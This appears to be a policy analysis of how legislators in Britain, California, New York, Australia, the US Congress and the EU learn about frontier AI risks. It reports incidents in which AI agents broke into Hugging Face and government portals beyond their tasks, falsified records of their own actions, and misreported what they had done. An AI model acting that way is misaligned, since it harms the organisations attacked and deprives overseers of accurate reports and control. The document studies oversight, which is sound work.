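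Some developers now ask for binding rules. OpenAI wants mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments, and Amodei would let governments block unsafe models. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* cautions that large companies can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals, so OpenAI's support is partly self-interested. A company that favours regulation in general may still fight an order to delay its own product.

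Companies could also decline to release their models in Britain, since the committee acknowledges that most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China. British businesses would then lose a useful product that attackers abroad could still use against them. Open-weight models weaken the regulator's position further, because Britons could download them without its approval.

Common rules with other countries would make leaving less attractive, since a company can give up British sales much more easily than British, European and American sales together. The committee wants ministers to publish within three months their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access and high-risk releases. According to SCL, it also insists that negotiations not delay safeguards at home. These safeguards could begin with duties that give a company little reason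 to leave, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

The last objection is that people don't yet agree on what a regulator should enforce. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A regulator that enforced a bad test would push companies to train their models to pass it. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that setting very high standards was one of the best ways to make AI contribute to innovation and growth, and praised the British standards body.

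In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, Sobel answers that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing growing risks too late. Much of the proposed law could also take effect before the standards exist. Officials could demand access to a model, or learn that its agents have escaped from a test, without an agreed limit on biological risk, and what they learned would help them write better standards. The power to ban a release needs firmer evidence, but ministers could hold a temporary emergency power until the regulator had that evidence.

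### The government's response

By early December 2026, ministers had not committed to either committee's proposed regulator. The Joint Committee made 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply was due by 14 November, but on 17 November Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected. If the government takes the customary two months to answer *Guardrails for growth*, that reply will arrive in mid-January 2027.

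The Prime Minister has come closer to the committees' view of the danger. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK lists his other three safeguards: developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess companies' risk management, and AI should benefit the public. The Commons committee also asks for incident reports and independent assessment, but wants a British law to require them. Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes G20 leaders will agree in November 2027. AISI is to publish draft technical standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

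Burnham also said that waiting for the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester before responding would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The new Cabinet committee, which he will chair, can start before then, but only an act of Parliament can give a regulator powers over companies. The committee that recommended the regulator asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, and the current one runs into 2027. Even if ministers accept the recommendation, the regulator may not be working by the time of the summit.

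## What the British Parliament has been able to find out

No act requires AISI to report to Parliament, so until a regulator exists, MPs can learn what the institute does only by asking or by waiting for a minister to tell them. In 2026 MPs tried written questions, letters, a hearing with the institute's director and a session with the Prime Minister. The results varied widely.

### Early promises and written answers

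In 2024, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at Bletchley Park. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. MPs could not question the companies concerned without knowing which they were.

In its formal reply in January 2025, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The following month, Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses up to date on the institute's work. The government never put AISI on a statutory footing, which left Parliament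 with the promise of updates. The minister decides when to give them and what to include.

Written questions get a faster response. In October 2025 an MP asked ministers to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing compulsory. According to Hansard, Narayan, then a junior minister, answered within eight days that AISI worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. In February 2026 an MP asked how the science department defined "loss of control" over AI, and whether other departments used the same definition. The answer came two weeks later. It opened with a statement that many experts took the possibility seriously, and it referred to AISI's research.

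Answers like these put a number or a particular wording on the record, but the questioner cannot interrupt. A total of 30 models does not show what the tests found or whether any developer refused the testers access.

### An unanswered question in July

MPs can follow up at a hearing, though they don't always do so. When three ministers appeared before the business committee on 8 July 2026, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked how Britain could depend less on the United States. He added that the Americans had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan replied at length about computer chips, saying Britain should secure enough of them, buy from more suppliers and design some of its own. According to the Business and Trade Committee transcript, he neither confirmed nor disputed the delay in that answer. Byrne then asked about other ways to reduce the risk, and the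 delay did not come up again in the exchange.

Byrne had introduced the ministers as the final panel of his inquiry into AI, business and work. Around the same time his committee asked to meet AISI itself.

### Two letters in September

AISI did not confirm that request until September. It then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He called the meeting central to the evidence his inquiry needed and asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September. He copied the letter to Narayan.

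The delay may have had an innocent cause, since the government was breaking up the department that housed AISI during those weeks and de Zoete was new to his post. Still, the National Cyber Security Centre answered MPs in less time than AISI took to confirm that it would meet them. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), on frontier models, is dated 25 June, and the reply is dated 16 July. The comparison is a little unfair to AISI, because a letter is easier to arrange than a meeting.

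Byrne had few ways to hurry AISI. A select committee can formally summon witnesses, but by convention ministers decide which officials appear. His most practical option was to embarrass the institute by publishing his complaint.

De Zoete told a committee chair plainly in a letter that nobody outside the United States had received access to Mythos 5.1. That letter is still the strongest official evidence of what happened.

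Ministers had been much more willing to talk about AISI's access to models when it had that access. In June the Lords heard that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to receive both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard. Westminster Brief records a similar claim in the Commons. In August Narayan told Reuters that no other country outside the United States could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. AISI lost some of that access weeks later, and MPs had to ask about the loss.

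The science committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, sent Narayan eight questions on 4 September, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Four were about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, what rules existed for reporting such incidents, how confident ministers were in developers' testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

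Her other four questions were about Matt Clifford, the former prime ministerial adviser who had explained AISI's access arrangements to MPs in 2023. Clifford chaired ARIA, the public research funder, and intended to remain chair after accepting what Onwurah called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Since ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI, she saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing him to hold both roles. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information passing from ARIA to Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford withdraw from particular decisions.

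ARIA already has the statute and the annual report to Parliament that AISI lacks. Even so, Onwurah was reacting to an announcement that had already been made, and she would not have learned of it in time from a yearly report.

She asked for a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it. It is unclear whether Narayan sent one. Some of the questions on Hugging Face got partial answers elsewhere, but none of these dealt with ARIA. Narayan had told Reuters in August that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes a speech on 12 October in which he cited a case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and reached private data, and said he expected Britain's defences to be breached too.

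### The hearing of 13 October

Byrne's committee reopened its inquiry after a run of public warnings from the industry. On 22 September it sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives should be personally responsible for the releases they approve. The committee also asked whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deception by models and loss of human control, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

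All four companies sent witnesses, who disagreed about mandatory rules. Liam Booth-Smith, who runs Anthropic's European policy, said that voluntary commitments were not enough and the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some duties to be mandatory, starting with incident reports, and thought a purely voluntary system was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) gives the fullest account of these exchanges.

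Larter did not reject legislation outright, and standards could be part of a law. Sherman's answer is weaker when applied to the models at issue. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had pointed out that existing regulators cannot test an AI system before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

The companies also described their own conduct, and MPs had limited means of checking it. Duff Gordon cited the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom". He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's head of safety systems had said more specifically that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and exceeded its permissions.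 Failing to refuse sounds like helping malicious users too readily, but she was describing a model that misbehaved without being asked to. MPs who had read her remarks could have pressed him on the difference.

Booth-Smith said Anthropic considered its released models safe, but he acknowledged dangers. He said Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that models could do real harm if they helped people make biological or chemical weapons.

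Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith were also asked what their companies would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a model. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once, and could stop training or deployment or cancel a release. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both added that their companies do not always control a model once another company is hosting it, as reported in TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Under Booth-Smith's answer, Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing. In June the company had launched Fable 5 after AISI found ways around the model's safeguards, and had then disputed the American government's evidence against it.

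The officials gave evidence last. De Zoete told MPs that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. If the institute thought a model dangerous, it would have no means of preventing its release. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, said when asked that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. The people in charge had now put on the record what anyone following AISI closely already knew, in terms a minister could not easily soften later. The government had promised a select committee 21 months earlier that it would legislate.

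On the same day, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat assessment nearby. He said the potential misuse of AI that worried him most was in biological weapons, though it had not yet happened. Byrne told Wired that the two events together summed up the state of British regulation.

He also said he had meant the hearing to expose the companies' differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair who sets out to prove a point may neglect questions that don't help prove it. MPs could easily get the director of AISI to admit that he cannot block a model, because he has no legal power to do so. They would have learned more about how well voluntary testing works by asking how many of the institute's warnings developers had ignored.

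### Insiders who can speak and insiders who can't

Four former employees of AI companies, whom Infobae described as whistleblowers, also took part. According to the Society for Computers and Law, former staff questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, as well as the contracts and financial incentives that can keep people quiet. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model.

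Former employees are not a representative sample, because those who leave satisfied rarely testify. They may also know little about changes made after they left. But they can tell a committee how a company reached a decision, while its policy chief has every reason to make that process sound more orderly than it was.

MPs had no comparable source inside AISI. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, claims that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, that they privately worry about the safety of new systems, and that many of them want the government to intervene more. The agreements presumably protect developers' secrets and security information, but they also mean that MPs hear the institute's view from its director and from ministers, and have little chance of learning whether its scientists disagree.

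### The letter that the Prime Minister read aloud

The committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which called for a regulator, on 18 November. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee for the first time. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions days earlier, and he thought AI tools had made it possible. He told the MPs that he had received a letter from AISI over the weekend, and he read parts of it to them.

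According to the passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was accelerating. AISI did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. It was "highly uncertain" but thought AI might come to improve faster than people could learn to supervise and restrain it. Burnham's account was fair because he read out the institute's doubts along with its warning.

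Some of the evidence behind the warning was already public. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the warning to the faster growth in AI's unaided cyber abilities that AISI had reported in May. But MPs had lacked the institute's overall judgement, which a line graph of cyber tasks does not provide.

10 Downing Street announced that the Prime Minister had asked AISI to publish the letter, so MPs heard an official warning within days of its arrival. A committee would have taken far longer to obtain the letter through correspondence, and probably could not have obtained it at all, because MPs did not know it existed.

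Parliament learned of the letter because the Prime Minister chose to disclose it. The letter supported his announcement of a Cabinet committee on AI and a campaign for an international agreement. A letter saying that his policy was inadequate, or that ministers had ignored earlier advice, would have been less useful to him, and he would have been free to keep it private. We can therefore infer little from this one disclosure about what happens to unwelcome advice.

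The session also favoured the witness over the MPs questioning him, because he chose the extracts they heard and the scientists responsible for the judgement were not there to explain it. If AISI had sent the letter to a committee a week earlier, members could have asked what evidence would change the institute's view, when it had first reached that view, and whether previous ministers had received similar warnings.

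Burnham said in the same session that he had doubted the need for an AI minister in Cabinet and "had to be persuaded" to appoint one. He was now very relieved that he had, and credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding of the issues. MPs usually hear about AISI through that minister, so if the government's understanding depended so much on one appointment, Parliament's did too.

### What MPs still lack

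By December MPs clearly understood AISI's legal position but had learned much less about how well the institute does its work. In Bovens's terms, its director had appeared before a forum, answered questions and heard a judgement, although the judgement was mostly about the law and the companies.

Parliament sees only the test results that AISI decides to publish. After the June debate on Fable 5, peers still lacked the details they needed to judge its release. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that a minister has assured the Lords that AISI's findings inform existing regulators, but this assurance does not show which regulators received findings or whether they acted on them.

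MPs know equally little about the terms on which AISI gets access to models. They know that developers can refuse access, but they have no regular list of which models AISI received, how long it had them and what it was not allowed to examine. This makes it very difficult for Parliament to check the central claim for voluntary testing, that companies show a partner more than they would show an enforcer.

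Advice to ministers stays private unless a minister releases it. The November letter is an exception, but it covers the general direction of the technology. Parliament could judge ministers better if it knew what AISI had told them about a particular model before its launch.

The quickest consequences followed the cyberattack. The government ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit the government to considering whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. The bill would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers, so it would not create a general duty on AI developers to report incidents, which OpenAI's witness had said he would accept. By early December, ministers had not committed to the committee's proposed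 regulator either.

### The government's case for discretion

Ministers have good reasons to withhold some of this. An exact description of how AISI got past a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same. If a committee report revealed the weaknesses of an unreleased model that a developer had shared in confidence, the developer would be more cautious about sharing another.

Under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials who give evidence to select committees do so on behalf of their ministers and do not normally disclose the advice they have given. Parliament has never formally accepted these rules, but they do have a purpose. If officials expected all their letters to be published, they would probably write more cautiously, and a judgement as uncertain as AISI's in November might never have reached the Prime Minister in writing.

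Discretion can also help in a negotiation. Narayan reportedly persuaded the White House to restore British access to new models in October, and a public row in the Commons might have made that harder. He argues that effective protection matters more than any single regulatory mechanism. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, pointed to AISI's close collaboration with industry and to its resources, which the government considers the best of any such institute.

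These arguments are good reasons to withhold technical details, confidential designs and frank advice, but much weaker reasons to withhold the name of a model, the dates on which AISI had it or the fact that a company refused. An attacker gains nothing from learning that testers had nine days instead of thirty. The case for quiet diplomacy also weakens once the negotiation is over, because ministers could then explain what happened.

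### Changes that would make scrutiny work

None of the changes below would require giving AISI powers over companies. The government could adopt most of them by agreement with a select committee, and an act of Parliament could make them harder to abandon.

| Change | Evidence that it is working |
|---|---|
| AISI sends Parliament a yearly list of the models it was offered, tested or refused, with dates | MPs learn of a refusal from the institute before they read about it |
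| Ministers tell a committee chair within a fixed time if AISI loses access it normally has | A question like Byrne's in July gets a direct answer |
| AISI reports how many serious weaknesses it found and how many developers fixed before launch | MPs can compare companies and see whether the share of repairs is rising |
| AISI's director appears before the same committee every year, with a senior scientist | Members return to last year's answers, and a request to meet does not wait two months |
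| Ministers publish AISI's general warnings after a set period, or explain to a committee why they cannot | Parliament sees some advice that embarrasses the government |

The yearly list comes closest to what the science committee wanted in 2024, and it would be cheap to produce. Developers might object if refusals were published, but a company that is proud of cooperating voluntarily should not mind a public record of when it cooperates.

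It would also help to make one committee responsible for overseeing AISI. In September, two committee chairs wrote about AI within three days of each other, one to the minister and one to the institute, while the Treasury Committee had been corresponding with the cyber agency. Several committees can notice more than a single committee can, but overseeing AISI requires MPs who know its work well enough to recognise an evasive answer. Some test results would still be too dangerous to discuss at a public hearing, and MPs could examine those only in private.

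More information would not guarantee that ministers acted on it. The government's reply to *Guardrails for Growth* will be an early test, because the committee identified ten specific gaps and ministers can say whether they accept each one, what they will do about it and by when. If they reject a recommendation but give evidence that MPs can examine, scrutiny will still have achieved something. Parliament would be roughly where it was in January 2025 if ministers only praised AISI's expertise and promised to keep the matter under review.

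## What legislators elsewhere are told

British MPs depend on ministers and on AISI's cooperation because no law sets out what Parliament must receive. California has such a law, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers report to a state agency, and legislators mostly learn what the agency passes on or publishes, which is much less than it receives.

### From a Californian developer to the Legislature

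The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds that Illinois later adopted. Each developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets round human oversight. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. With each new model it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

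Anyone can read these documents, but their quality depends on the company. California State Assembly analysts noted that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company may also redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why.

Other information goes in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Every three months, the company sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries cover unreleased models, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries.

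Developers also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

| Information | Who receives it first | What reaches the Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | The public | The published text, with redactions |
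| Summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing automatically |
| Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027; full reports if officials choose to send them |
| Warnings from safety employees | The attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues | A yearly anonymised summary of those the attorney general reviewed; full reports if officials choose to send them |

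A legislator who reads the yearly summaries should learn roughly how many incidents the office reviewed and what kinds they were. The summaries will not name the companies involved, and need not say when a company discovered a problem, whether it reported the problem on time or whether it fixed it. Because the law covers only a few companies, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. Legislators can ask for a full report, and officials may supply it after considering trade secrets and security. But the reports are exempt from public records requests, so a legislator might not know that a report exists.

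Two other clauses could reduce what California receives. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict, even when that rule doesn't require them to report anything to California. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### The attack that did not count

State officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The January 2027 summary could therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

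The reason is how a critical incident is defined. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

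The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does, when deciding whether to report. The OpenAI agents had practised falsifying records of their own actions during a hacking test, but a company can easily conclude that small-scale fakes in a test do not meet that standard.

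State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. State lawmakers also told the site it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law they had passed. In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of AI (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the agreement as a replacement for legislation.

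Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. In September he signed the two Californian auditing bills described earlier, and on 18 September he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In it he asked state agencies to recommend further changes by 16 November and to advise whether developers should report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

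OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But a duty to monitor helps legislators only if the company must also report what it finds.

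*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's basic approach. It argues that a first law should generate evidence for later ones, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. It also says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law missed the year's most useful case, which is a serious gap by the paper's own argument that a first law should generate evidence.

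### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026. It requires incident reports within 72 hours (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

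The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules under the act, whereas SB 53 lets California's emergency office make rules only to recognise federal standards. The New York office will also register developers, charge them fees and publish yearly reports on AI safety risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version signed in December 2025.

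In that version, the 72 hours began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. If the final text keeps this wording, a company that investigates slowly can report much later than three days after the first alarm. Davis Polk notes that the office may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

New York's definition of an incident appears to be nearly the same as California's. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki and a secondary source, lists the same four kinds of incident and dates the first yearly report to 2028. New York's definition would therefore probably have missed the Hugging Face attack too, and the state's legislators may wait a year or more for their first official summary. In the meantime, they can read companies' frameworks and transparency reports, which describe plans and test results but need not disclose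 that a company's agents have escaped.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

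The breach took place on 18 June in San Francisco, when it was early morning on 19 June in Australia. Using Australian dates, OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government and 109 days to answer questions in Parliament. Some accounts start from the American date and finish on the Australian one, which adds a day to each figure.

| Date in Australia | Days since breach | What happened | What prompted it |
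|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | Its research task |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI staff recorded the breach internally | A review of old runs after the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | OpenAI's own decision |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirmed the flaw, told the national cyber agency and took the portal offline | Its own investigation |
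| 19 September | 92 | The responsible minister's staff told the Prime Minister's office | The minister's briefing |
| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee | The committee's inquiry |
| 23 November | 157 | The minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled the papers | A request from Senator Fatima Payman |

No law specifically about AI incidents required OpenAI to send its email. The government was still considering a compulsory reporting scheme when Kwon appeared before the committee in October. Australia's general data-breach scheme covers personal information, and OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for "our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

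SB 53 already applied to OpenAI in California, but this breach caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it. If it did, and if it discovered the breach on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 15 August. Either report would have gone to an American state agency, and Australia would have had to learn of the breach from that agency or from OpenAI.

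A shorter deadline would also have saved at most 29 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI's staff had noticed anything, and reporting rules that start at discovery can't shorten that delay. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

The government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an address where the public reports security flaws, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. On 18 September, officials described the breach as "low impact" in a note for the minister and saw no regulatory implications. Within three weeks the government was considering compulsory reporting. Also on 18 September, a security official at Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. The company and the agency could therefore both have kept it from Parliament for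 longer.

On 19 September a member of the minister's staff suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted the agency soon afterwards.

At the hearing, the committee learned that OpenAI agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's witness said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

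OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The committee still got useful answers, but only because the foreign company chose to send a representative. Senators learned more about the government from the papers tabled in November, which showed when each official learned of the breach and how seriously they took it. British MPs have never been able to see the same information about AISI's warnings.

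### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have mostly had to request information by letter. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026), and the government's testing centre stopped publishing its assessments in June.

After the Hugging Face attack, House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company provided some of them a week late. By then it had published its own report, and METR and Redwood had published theirs. Representative Greg Casar still objected, writing to Altman, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release."

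On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October. He asked about every time its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system since the company was founded, and why OpenAI had carried on testing after seeing signs of trouble.

Hawley's letter relied heavily on the METR and Redwood report, including for the claim that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. However, MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the investigators had not established when OpenAI found out. Hawley may turn out to be right, but the report could not show it because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover OpenAI's own response. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had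 redacted important details and that the investigators could not run the model behind 95% of the attack activity.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models themselves, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Specialists could do more with training records or raw logs than most senators' offices could, but Congress would then depend on the agencies to tell it what they found. OpenAI's spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to the company's investigation and published report.

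The Senate received METR's written testimony at the end of September. That month Congress also learned, at the same time as the public, that OpenAI agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI disclosed this after reviewing its models' behaviour (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

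Recipients do not have to answer these letters. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Democrats are in the minority in both chambers of this Congress and normally cannot issue one on their own. Hawley's party has the votes to issue one, though he began with a request.

Subpoenas have not yet achieved much more. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it, but said the company still had not given him detailed information about dozens of incidents. A court may now order it to provide more. In September, Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties had also written to Congress to urge regulation, citing critical cyber incidents at several developers (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

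### What the European Parliament receives

The European Parliament helped write the AI Act but has little part in its daily enforcement. The act does not require the Commission's AI Office to forward developers' incident and safety reports to members of the Parliament, and its confidentiality rules discourage officials from sharing them.

Members receive periodic reviews instead. As adopted in 2024, the act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office and report to the Parliament and the member states' governments by August 2028, two years after enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began. The Commission must consider whether the office has enough powers and resources. Members could learn a good deal from the review about how enforcement works without learning about any particular model.

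Between reviews, members can send written questions and call commissioners and officials to committee hearings. This resembles the British arrangement, except that the body they ask about has real powers over developers. Members can also object to how the Commission interprets the act. In March 2025 several members who had negotiated the act complained that the draft code of practice would make it voluntary for developers to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They could do so because the drafts were public. They would find it much harder to challenge a decision about a confidential safety report.

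### Employees who go to legislators

An employee can tell legislators about an incident that no statute covers and no company has announced. But many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

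SB 53 goes further than most of these laws. It protects safety employees who report a reasonable belief that a developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and inform directors every quarter.

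But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while training a model might not qualify. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

SB 53 also leaves the state Legislature off its list of people a worried employee can turn to. California's older whistleblower law protects testimony at a public body's hearing, but only when the employee reasonably believes it reveals a violation of the law. A safety researcher who tells a state senator about something dangerous but legal therefore has no clear protection, even though the senator may be the person best placed to change the law.

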